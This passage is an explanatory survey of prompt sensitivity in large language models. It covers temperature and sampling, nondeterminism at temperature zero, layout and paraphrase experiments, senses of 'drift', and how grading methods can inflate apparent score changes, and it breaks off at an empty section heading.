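# Prompt sensitivity and prompt design as a cause of apparent inconsistency in large language models

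## What counts as inconsistency, and what can cause it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. People use it through chat products such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other software send it requests. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including the user's question and any instructions, examples and earlier conversation.

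Users often complain that a model answers the same question differently from one day to the next, that a small rewording changes the answer, or that the model has got worse because a request that worked a few months earlier now fails. Researchers call the effect of rewording *prompt sensitivity*, and measure it as the change in a model's answers or test scores when the prompt changes but its meaning does not. This effect is hard to separate from other causes because several things have usually changed at once when a person notices a different answer. The wording is slightly different, most answers depend partly on chance, and the provider may have altered the model or the machines it runs on.

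*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, separates differences of wording from differences of action. Two summaries can be worded differently and serve equally well, but a database query that selects records marked "active" returns different records from one that selects those marked "active" or "pending", even though the queries differ by only a few characters. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) describes two measures from Atil and colleagues that draw a similar distinction. One requires the full text of two outputs to match, and the other requires only the answer to match.

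People can disagree about whether two prompts mean the same thing. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025) opens with two requests that it treats as equivalent. The first is for a brief explanation of an MRI result for a junior physician, and the second is for a walk through the scan as if for a medical trainee. The second omits the word "brief", so a longer answer to it would be a reasonable response to a different request.

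### From prompt to answer

Software called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. The model then computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. These scores can depend on the whole text so far, so even a stray line break near the start of a prompt can affect them. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

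$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting above zero. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which an assistant handling a refund request has only four possible next tokens.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
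| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At T = 1 the exponentials of the four logits are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 19.125. The most likely token therefore has a probability of 12.182 / 19.125 = 0.637. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on that token, and higher ones spread it more evenly across all four.

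The software then draws one token according to these probabilities. It generates a random number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a number below 0.637 selects the order lookup, one from 0.637 to 0.839 selects the escalation, and higher numbers select the other tokens. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Since each token becomes input for those after it, one different draw early on can lead to an entirely different answer. *Resampling noise* is the variation between answers when the same model receives the same prompt more than once.

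The random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called the seed, so in principle a fixed seed repeats the draws exactly. Commercial services do not guarantee identical responses, however. According to Microsoft's documentation page *reproducible output*, responses can still vary when both the seed and the identifier of the serving configuration match.

### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

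At a temperature of zero, the softmax formula would divide by zero, so implementations usually take the highest-scoring token every time. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no random draw, but repeated requests often return different texts.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them affects the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, gives an extreme case: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, and $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. But rounding alone does not explain why the order would change between two identical requests. Horace He disputes the common explanation that it changes because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order. According to the post, the same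 matrix multiplication, run a thousand times on a GPU, gives the same result down to the last bit, and the usual computation from prompt to logits contains no step that depends on which core finishes first.

He traces the variation to batch size. A server processes requests from many users together, and the routines that add up long rows of numbers divide the work differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on traffic, so a user's logits shift very slightly with the number of other people using the service at that moment, although none of their text enters the answer.

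He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a version of Qwen3-235B, a model anyone can download. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are true. He then switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical.

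Hardware has a similar effect, and it can change test scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (three sizes). In a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME'24 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, which is fewer than three of the contest's 30 problems. On the larger MATH500 test, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, it fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500. He's post quotes the paper's explanation, which relies on the timing of parallel threads, as an example of the mistaken one, but the measurements don't depend on that explanation.

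Rounding errors this small matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs diverged at a point where "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run, while in the second "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found, across several GPUs and models, that the noise has a negligible effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A long chain of reasoning contains many more near-ties than a one-word answer.

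Model-serving software can be made deterministic, but it then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving models, built a deterministic mode on He's work, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving frameworks have begun to adopt the method. In He's speed test, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 with the better of his two deterministic versions. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown, in which a batch of 11 requests ran at 415 tokens per second when just one of them needed determinism, compared with 931 under ordinary processing. The paper suggests that this slowdown may explain why operators mostly keep deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

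Some newer models no longer let users set the temperature. A request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and in 2025 Microsoft listed temperature as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on its Azure service. With these models, experimenters have to send each prompt many times and examine the distribution of answers.

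### Forms of prompt

Most experiments on prompts compare a few standard forms. Here is one question in three of them.

| Form | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Three pens cost £2. What do twelve pens cost? |
| Few-shot | Six eggs cost £3. What do eighteen eggs cost? £9. Two tickets cost £5. What do eight tickets cost? £20. Three pens cost £2. What do twelve pens cost? |
| Chain-of-thought | Three pens cost £2. What do twelve pens cost? Think step by step, then give the answer. |

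A zero-shot prompt states the task without solved examples, and a few-shot prompt puts a few before the question. A chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning first; AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* calls "think step by step" the standard wording for this. Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting can be combined by including reasoning in the solved examples. To test a model on many questions, researchers insert each question into a *prompt template*, a fixed wording and layout. The template includes labels, line breaks and the order of the examples, none of which affects the correct answer.

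Reasoning models blur the comparison between zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts because they are trained to reason before answering, whether or not the prompt tells them to. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers cannot switch off that model's reasoning and can only adjust its depth through a setting called effort. A zero-shot prompt to a reasoning model can therefore produce the written reasoning that once required a chain-of-thought prompt.

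Users of chat products also rarely write the whole prompt. The operator adds a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text, and users usually cannot see it.

### Causes of a changed answer, and how to isolate them

| Cause | What differs | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A different prompt | Wording, layout, examples, system prompt or earlier conversation | Weights, serving system, settings and grading, with many runs of each prompt so that chance averages out |
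| Resampling noise | The draw of tokens, or rounding that varies with the batch | Everything under the experimenter's control, including every character of the prompt |
| A grading error | The mark, while the answer stays the same | The answers: save the texts and grade them again |
| A change in the model's weights | The model | Prompts, settings, serving system and grading, again with many runs |
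| A change in the serving system or its settings | Hardware, number format, software or default settings | Weights, prompts and grading, again with many runs |

A user who repeats a question may not be sending the model the same prompt, because the application may add saved memories or retrieved documents that have since changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) count three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the platform X, got a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Users could easily have mistaken each incident for a change in the model.

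Grading errors can be isolated without running the model again, but they are easy to mistake for prompt sensitivity. If rewording a prompt changes the model's answer from "£8" to "eight pounds", a strict grader marks the correct answer wrong and the score drops. More elaborate methods, such as log-likelihood scoring (by the probability of each answer option) or an LLM judge (a second model that marks the text), introduce their own errors.

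People outside a company find it very hard to tell a change in a model's weights from a change in the system that serves it. Providers move models to new hardware, and some may quietly store the weights in a less precise number format to save money. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the output probabilities of 189 API endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models, and flagged 37 suspected changes. Their method detects changes but doesn't identify their cause. Researchers who download a model and run it themselves avoid this problem.

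For a closed model, the nearest substitute is a *snapshot*, a dated version that the provider promises not to change. Snapshots are eventually retired, however. Anthropic scheduled claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 for retirement on 30 November 2026, fourteen months after the date in its name, and its users then had to switch to another model. Switching tends to change more than the weights. A request that leaves the effort setting blank runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 but ran at high on Claude Opus 5. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens than before.

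### Senses of "drift"

Papers on this subject use "drift" for different things. Li and colleagues use it for differences between answers to paraphrases of one prompt, which is prompt sensitivity. Nicholson uses "baseline behavioural drift" for variation among repeated runs of an identical prompt, which is resampling noise. Neither involves change over time, although Nicholson also records a broader "behavioural drift", a progressive change in a model's responses.

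In the older machine-learning literature, "drift" refers to changes in the world. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs a system receives, from concept drift, a change in the correct output for a given input. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) illustrates concept drift with face recognition systems, which engineers had to adapt to masks during the coronavirus pandemic. It also reports "semantic drift", in which a text strays from its subject as it gets longer.

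*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) defines model drift as a shift in a model's outputs without any update visible to the team running the product. The paper's examples are silent updates by the provider, changes in what users send, and prompts that have grown too long. Only silent updates change the model, since the other two are changes in the prompts. From here on, drift means a change over time in how a named model or service responds to the same prompt.

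### Capability and behaviour

A model's *capability* is what it can do under some prompt, and its *behaviour* is what it does under the prompt at hand. AI as Normal Technology links capabilities mostly to pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, and behaviour to fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that developers repeat regularly. Fine-tuning can bring out a capability or suppress it. Reasoning models fit this division less neatly, because they learn to reason in later training. The distinction still matters when interpreting test results. Success under one prompt is evidence of a capability, barring a lucky guess, but failure under one prompt is only weak evidence against it, because another wording might have worked. The distinction may matter less to someone whose product has just broken. AI as Normal Technology points out that people put a lot of work into finding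 prompts that suit their task, and a change in behaviour can undo that work as thoroughly as the loss of a capability would.

A prompt that stayed the same from March to June cannot by itself explain a difference between those months, but it can make a small change in the model look like a lost ability. Suppose that "yes" is the right answer to every question in a test, and that under the test's prompt the logit for "yes" is always 0.08 above the logit for "no". If those are the only two possible tokens, their probabilities are 52% and 48%. Greedy decoding gives "yes" every time, and the model scores 100%. If fine-tuning then lowers the gap by 0.16, the probabilities swap, greedy decoding gives "no" every time, and the score falls to zero. At a temperature of 1, the same update would have moved the expected score from 52% to 48%. Under another prompt that initially gave "yes" a lead of 3,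 the update would have lowered the probability of a right answer from 95% to 94%, and greedy decoding would still have scored 100%. AI as Normal Technology argues that a shift in default guesses of roughly this kind caused much of GPT-4's apparent decline in the 2023 dispute.

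## Experiments that change only the wording or layout of a prompt

Researchers who study prompt sensitivity write the same request in several ways and compare a model's scores. They often report the *spread*, the difference between the best and worst score over a set of equivalent prompts:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

Here $p_i$ is one of the prompt templates, $D$ is the set of test questions and $m$ is the score, usually accuracy. A model that gets 70% of the questions right with one template, 64% with another and 58% with a third has a spread of 12 percentage points. The spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so adding templates can never shrink it. The same model will therefore tend to have a larger spread over thousands of templates than over ten.

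### Changes of layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) used this measure in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, a study of layout alone. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules for generating layouts, in which a template is a series of fields. Each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. The rules can change the capitals in a label, the separator after it, the spacing between fields and the numbering of answer options, but not the label's wording. The example below, adapted from an illustration in the paper, shows one question in two formats that differ only in separators and capitals.

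| Part of the prompt | First format | Second format |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Which of the two words, A or B, comes first in the sentence? | Which of the two words, A or B, comes first in the sentence? |
| Sentence | SENTENCE: The quick brown fox jumps | Sentence - The quick brown fox jumps |
| Options | OPTIONS: (A) fox; (B) brown | Options - (A) fox; (B) brown |
| Space for the answer | ANSWER: | Answer - |

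The right answer is B in both, and few readers would notice the difference.

Such a grammar produces hundreds of formats, and trying every question in every format takes a lot of computation. The paper's search program, FormatSpread, uses a method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy. It draws one random value from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution with the number of right and wrong answers. It repeats these steps, so most of the tests go to promising formats. After using half the budget, it searches for the worst format in the same way, starting from the distributions it has already updated. For 320 formats and 2,500 questions, a complete test would take 800,000 answers. FormatSpread came within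 two points of the true spread using 5% of them.

Sclar and colleagues ran 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five solved examples in each prompt, and kept those examples the same across formats. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. A wider search over 320 formats gave GPT-3.5 a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. LLaMA-2-70B, a much larger relative of the 13B model, had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6, so size alone gave no protection. (The researchers graded GPT-3.5 on its written text and LLaMA-2-70B on its probabilities, which makes those two sets of figures hard to compare with each other.)

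Most single edits changed accuracy far less than these maxima. Changing the labels "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy on one task from 61.4% to 71.4%, but under probability-based grading, only 11% of single edits changed accuracy by five points or more.

A format that suits one model may not suit another. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B for 57% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was only 61% even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Comparing two models on a single format can therefore favour one of them by accident. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, switching to a different format put the other model ahead by at least two points 14% of the time.

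On one stereotype-classification task, which prompt format was better depended on the grading method. When the researchers graded by which option had the highest probability, accuracy was 4.3% with colons after the labels "passage" and "answer" and 82.6% without them. When they graded the written text instead, accuracy for a nearly identical pair of formats was 61.2% with colons and 33.2% without. The layout clearly affected the model, but *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that, more generally, grading inflates prompt sensitivity.

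### Changes of wording

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested reworded instructions across 39 tasks, 20 models and 6.5 million test instances. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions and discarded the versions that a human annotator judged wrong. This left an average of 240 paraphrases per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple word puzzles, and 175 for BIG-bench Hard, a set of more difficult problems. For the other 14 tasks, they used paraphrases that people had written after the models' training, so the models could not have memorised them.

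Some very small edits changed accuracy greatly. The model Nous-Hermes scored 4% when the instruction "Create a word that does not include the letter…" ended in a full stop and 65% when it ended in a colon. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average but raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model in the same family, by 46. Changing a comma to a colon raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on a rhyming question from 8% to 85%. The researchers chose these pairs because the effects were large, so these examples don't show how common such effects are.

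The rankings are better evidence about the usual case. To measure how far different paraphrases agreed on the order of the models, Mizrahi and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's W:

$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S = \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2, \qquad S_{\max} = \frac{m^2\, n\,(n^2-1)}{12}$$

Each of $m$ paraphrases produces a ranking of $n$ models, $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks that model $i$ receives, and $\bar{R}$ is the average of those sums. $S$ is large when the sums differ widely, and $S_{\max}$ is its value when every paraphrase gives the same order. Suppose two paraphrases rank three models. If both give the order 1, 2, 3, the sums are 2, 4 and 6, and W is 1. If the second reverses the order, every sum is 4 and W is 0.

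For the word puzzles, W was between 0.27 and 0.54, so the models' rankings changed considerably depending on the paraphrase. For BIG-bench Hard, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. On 15 of these 25 tasks, the researchers found two valid paraphrases that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

The gap between the two benchmarks may exist because every BIG-bench Hard prompt included an example of how to lay out the answer, while the word-puzzle prompts did not. Showing a model the expected format leaves fewer ways for it to make a mistake. But the tasks also differed, and the researchers left out the smaller models on BIG-bench Hard, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

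A benchmark's original wording may also overstate how well models perform. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, the original instructions scored higher than the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases. For the oldest model, davinci, the advantage averaged 21 points. Users who word the task themselves should expect scores closer to the paraphrase average.

### Larger experiments and newer models

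These two studies used models that almost nobody would choose today. *DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, repeated the experiment on newer small open models: three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), OLMo and Mistral-7B. They took 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets and varied five things together: the numbering of the options (6 ways), the separator (7), the order of the options (6), the phrasing of the instruction (13), and the number of solved examples (zero or five). The combinations give 6,552 prompts per question, and the published collection holds about 250 million outputs.

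OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. HellaSwag offers four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and a model has to pick wrong options consistently to score 1%. The order of the options may explain this range. Some templates always put the correct option in the same place, so a model that always picked the first option would score 100% when the correct one came first and 0% when it always came later. Such a bias toward one position is a real weakness, but a different one from misunderstanding a rephrased instruction.

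Averaging over the same collection gives much smaller differences. When Habba and colleagues averaged over the other four features, Mistral-7B's accuracy differed by 8 points between the best and worst phrasings of the instruction. The best format again varied by model. OLMo did best with options numbered in Greek letters, which ranked only third for Mistral.

Changing a multiple-choice template is very different from how people rephrase a question. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) rewrote the problems themselves. They tested eight open models, from 7 to 34 billion parameters, on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU (factual multiple choice) and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). One language model rewrote the problems, a second discarded rewrites that changed the correct answer, and a third graded the results. This left an average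 of about 20 rewrites per problem. Some were plain paraphrases, while others recast the problem as a story, code or a question a farmer or chef might ask.

Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems as originally worded. It solved 99.2% in at least one version, but only 38.2% in every version. Across all models and benchmarks, the gap between these best and worst cases averaged 74.7 percentage points.

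### Worst case and typical case

Phi-4's 38.2% is based on the worst version of each problem, which may differ from problem to problem, so it isn't the score of any single prompt. A model with a 95% chance of solving each version of a problem, independently of the others, would solve all 21 versions of only about 34% of the problems, since $0.95^{21} \approx 0.34$. A model can therefore have a very low worst-case score even if it does well on almost every wording. Real failures cluster on particular wordings, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how much the worst case depends on the number of attempts.

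In Thakur and colleagues' results on GSM8K, at least one rewording broke 59% of the answers Phi-4 originally got right and 94% of those Mistral-7B got right. Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B, which had the highest original scores of the eight models, had the lowest shares of broken answers, so stronger models were less fragile by this measure. Thakur and colleagues conclude instead that the strongest models depend most on wording, because rewording makes them lose many more correct answers than they gain. Much of that imbalance is arithmetic, since a model that starts at 93% has far more right answers to lose than wrong answers to fix.

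Chance may also account for some of the changed answers. The researchers ran each version once at temperature zero, assuming this removed random variation. That assumption is doubtful, because the Feynman experiment in the previous section produced 80 different texts from one prompt at temperature zero. When the researchers added white space to the problems, 11.7% of correct answers became wrong, but without repeated runs of the original problems, it is unclear how many would have changed anyway. The results also depended on which models did the rewriting, checking and grading. With different models in these roles, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%.

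Qwen3-8B solved only 48% of the original GSM8K problems, compared with 87.6% for the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B. A fault in the set-up, such as a limit that cut answers short, seems a more likely explanation than poor arithmetic. If there was such a limit, some of the apparent effect of wording on Qwen3-8B would come from certain versions of the problems leading to longer answers, which were then cut off.

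An experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues, published in October 2026, found no reliable effect of rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* studies how models choose between protecting a person or animal in little danger and protecting an object about to be damaged. In one scene, steady rain is falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model must say which it would move under cover first. To check that their results did not depend on phrasing, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash reword all 285 prompts. Two other models checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording, and 262 passed. The researchers read 50 of these themselves and found no change of meaning.

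They then ran each reworded prompt four times on four models. The table gives the percentage of responses that put the person or animal first.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69 | 11.74 | −2.96 (−6.30 to +0.28) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37 | 19.47 | +2.10 (−4.82 to +9.06) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70 | 15.65 | −1.05 (−5.64 to +3.78) |
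| Jev 1.13 | 78.63 | 73.00 | −5.63 (−22.27 to +9.78) |

Every interval includes zero. So do the four intervals for a second measure, the share of prompts on which a model put the person or animal first at least once in four tries. For the first three models, this rules out an average shift of more than about ten points, but for Jev 1.13 a fall of 20 points would still fit the data. Content had a much clearer effect than phrasing in a related experiment with other models. When the researchers inserted into a model's reasoning a sentence saying that protecting the living takes priority over property, the share of responses that put the person or animal first rose by 19 to 38 points.

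This result and the large losses in *The Wording Effect* can both be right. Li and colleagues measured an average over hundreds of prompts, which stays the same if a rewording changes ten answers one way and ten the other, while Thakur and colleagues counted each changed answer. The average may reassure a company that wants to know how often its model makes a certain kind of choice, but it is less reassuring for a user who asks a single question once.

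### Which changes matter most

Some kinds of change do much more harm than others. *The Wording Effect* found that breaking a problem into a series of smaller explicit questions did the most damage, causing models to lose 48.9% of the answers they had got right. They lost 41.2% when a problem was recast as a program and 27.9% when it was retold as a story. Recasting a problem as a program also corrected 21.6% of wrong answers, more than any other change. The most harmful changes were largely the same across the eight models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. This pattern is much stronger than the one Sclar and colleagues found for punctuation and spacing. Perhaps a major rewrite makes a problem harder for most models, while the effect of replacing a dash with a colon is more or less random.

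*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) also reports that the effect depends on the kind of change. It used questions from the MedMCQA benchmark to compare general models (GPT-3.5 and Llama 3) with medical ones (BioLlama3, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT). Some changes swapped medical terms for synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and others altered the sentence structure. The models mostly coped with simple substitutions but often failed when the structure changed or the prompt included misleading context, and training on medical text did not prevent these failures.

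In the paper's worked example, a 72-year-old smoker has a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, and the prompt asks for a diagnosis in a set format. The original prompt produced the correct diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, in that format. With different vocabulary, the diagnosis stayed the same but the response no longer followed the format. With a different sentence structure, the diagnosis changed to pulmonary oedema, which is wrong. One case can't show how often this happens, and all of these models are old by the standards of 2026. Still, a single accuracy figure could easily merge these two kinds of failure, since a strict program might reject both altered responses even though only one contains a medical error.

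Alkaeed's review of earlier work suggests that stronger models are less affected by distractions. In one experiment it cites, irrelevant sentences lowered performance by 20% for LLaMA-2-7B and 38% for a Mistral model, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. In another, reordering the answer options lowered GPT-4's performance by about 2.8%.

The request itself also makes a difference, since some leave more room for interpretation. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten new versions of each, a model called Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok 4 Fast marked the answers out of 100. For every instruction, the researchers compared the average mark over the 11 versions with the standard deviation, a measure of how much the marks varied. The best-fitting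 line was

$$\text{average mark} = 93.60 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation}$$

and it accounted for 70% of the variation in the averages. An instruction whose marks had a standard deviation of 5 would have a predicted average of 88, and one with a standard deviation of 20 an average of 72. In other words, Qwen-plus was steadiest on the tasks it did well.

The paper overstates this pattern by calling it a scaling law. Marks cannot exceed 100, so eleven of them can average 95 only if few are low, and that alone would produce some of the pattern. Each version was also run only once, so the effect of wording cannot be separated from chance or inconsistent marking.

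Xie and colleagues then looked for short phrases that were unusually common in the instructions that got consistently high marks. They found technical terms such as "algorithm" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". A program that added both kinds of phrase to other prompts reduced the variation in marks by 40.7% on coding tasks. This is useful for writing prompts, but it isn't evidence about equivalent wordings, because the added phrases can change the request. In one of the paper's examples, "fix the code" becomes "debug the implementation based on syntax standards", which is a narrower request.

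The effect of a model's size and age is less clear. Layout affected the larger and smaller LLaMA-2 models about equally. In *The Wording Effect*, the models that started with higher scores lost a smaller share of their correct answers, but they differed from the other models in much more than size. The null result comes from recent and capable models, but the task was unusual, and the careful paraphrases kept the two options in their original order. None of these experiments tested an old model and a new one on the same rewrites of the same problems, with enough repeated runs to separate the effect of wording from chance.

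### Do the "equivalent" prompts mean the same?

An experiment on rewording overstates prompt sensitivity if some of the rewordings change the task. When Mizrahi and colleagues checked their automatic paraphrases by hand, they rejected 10% of those for the word puzzles and about 16% of those for BIG-bench Hard. A second annotator checked a sample, and agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for the puzzles but only 0.49 for BIG-bench Hard, so even careful readers can disagree about what counts as a valid paraphrase. The rankings of the models were almost the same after the researchers removed the bad paraphrases. Such errors are therefore less of a concern for comparisons between models than for claims about worst cases, where a single faulty paraphrase can turn a solved problem into a failed one.

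Some of the paired prompts in the other experiments may differ in meaning. Alkaeed's method replaced "auscultation", listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used for this. Two of the five kinds of rewrite in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* deliberately added vagueness or unrelated background, and an answer to a vaguer request may reasonably be less precise. Thakur and colleagues used a language model to check their rewrites and did not compare its judgments with human ones.

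In the paper's leading example, the original problem gives the thickness of two books, says that a third is 5 mm thinner than the second and a fourth is twice as thick as the first, and asks for the total. The version that Phi-4 failed instead asks, "How much less thick is the third book than the second book?", which the original had given as a fact. The paper prints only part of the rewrite, but if the rest does not supply the missing figure, Phi-4 was correct to reply that it had too little information. The same rewriting method produced the most damaging changes in the study.

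Some failures can't be explained this way. Another problem asks for the total price of four apples at $3 each and two oranges at $5 each. Qwen3-8B solved the original version but got it wrong when the sale was set at a farmers' market, though the answer was still $22. The results of the layout experiments are the hardest to explain away, because changing a colon to a dash leaves every word of the request in place.

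*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compares how human annotators and language models respond to the same variations in instructions for classifying texts. Changing the set of labels or their format affected both groups. Typing errors and a reversed order of labels affected the people less than the models. Some sensitivity to the choice of labels may therefore reflect real ambiguity in the task, but ambiguity is a poor explanation for a model's sensitivity to typing errors.

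## Re-grading experiments: how much of the change comes from scoring

A reworded prompt can lower a model's test score under a strict grader just by changing the form of correct answers. To measure this effect, researchers have graded models in two ways on the same set of prompts and compared how much the scores vary with each method.

### Three ways to grade an answer

In log-likelihood scoring, the model doesn't have to write anything. For each answer option, the grader calculates how probable the model finds that text as a continuation of the prompt, and it takes the most probable option as the model's answer:

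$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \log P(a_i \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question as the prompt presents it and $a_i$ is the text of option $i$. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long or unusual phrase tends to score low even when it is the right answer. To compensate, some graders divide the log probability by the option's length.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, give an example from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The question is about identifying a mineral, and the correct option describes what geologists call a streak test. The table shows the scores from a one-billion-parameter model, where scores closer to zero mean higher probability.

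| Option | Most probable wording | Score as written | Score in most probable wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile (correct) | "Streak test" | −28.9 | −10.6 |
| Heat the mineral until it melts | "Melt it" | −14.7 | −12.1 |
| Dip the mineral in acid | "Acid dip" | −13.9 | −13.7 |
| Weigh the mineral | Unchanged | −11.6 | −11.6 |

With the options as written, "Weigh the mineral" scores highest and the model gets no credit. But the model assigns "Streak test" a probability almost 90 million times higher than the description of the same procedure, and the correct option scores highest when each option is given its most probable wording.

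In pattern matching, a program searches the model's written response for a fixed expression, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter, or compares the response's words with those of a reference answer. If the model had written "streak test", a word-by-word comparison with the option above would have found no words in common. Graders often have fallback rules, which can introduce other errors. According to *ABCD* (2026), the usual grader for MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J if its earlier attempts to find an answer fail. That rule would record "Option C, I think" as option I.

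How often grading programs fail depends heavily on the model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern matching could not extract an answer from 98.7% of the smallest EuroLLM model's ARC-Easy responses, but had no failures with the two larger ones. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its output had to match the reference exactly and 80.0% when it only had to begin with the right answer. Gemma-4 produced only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, so its score was either 100% or 0.2% depending on whether the unreadable ones were excluded or counted as wrong. A grader that rejected working code because of the formatting marks around it contributed to the 2023 claims that GPT-4 had got worse.

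An LLM judge reads the question and decides whether the response matches the reference answer. It would probably accept "streak test". Many researchers now combine the methods. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), for example, describes a grader that tries five patterns on each response but gives priority to the letter that a language model extracts.

### The same templates under two graders

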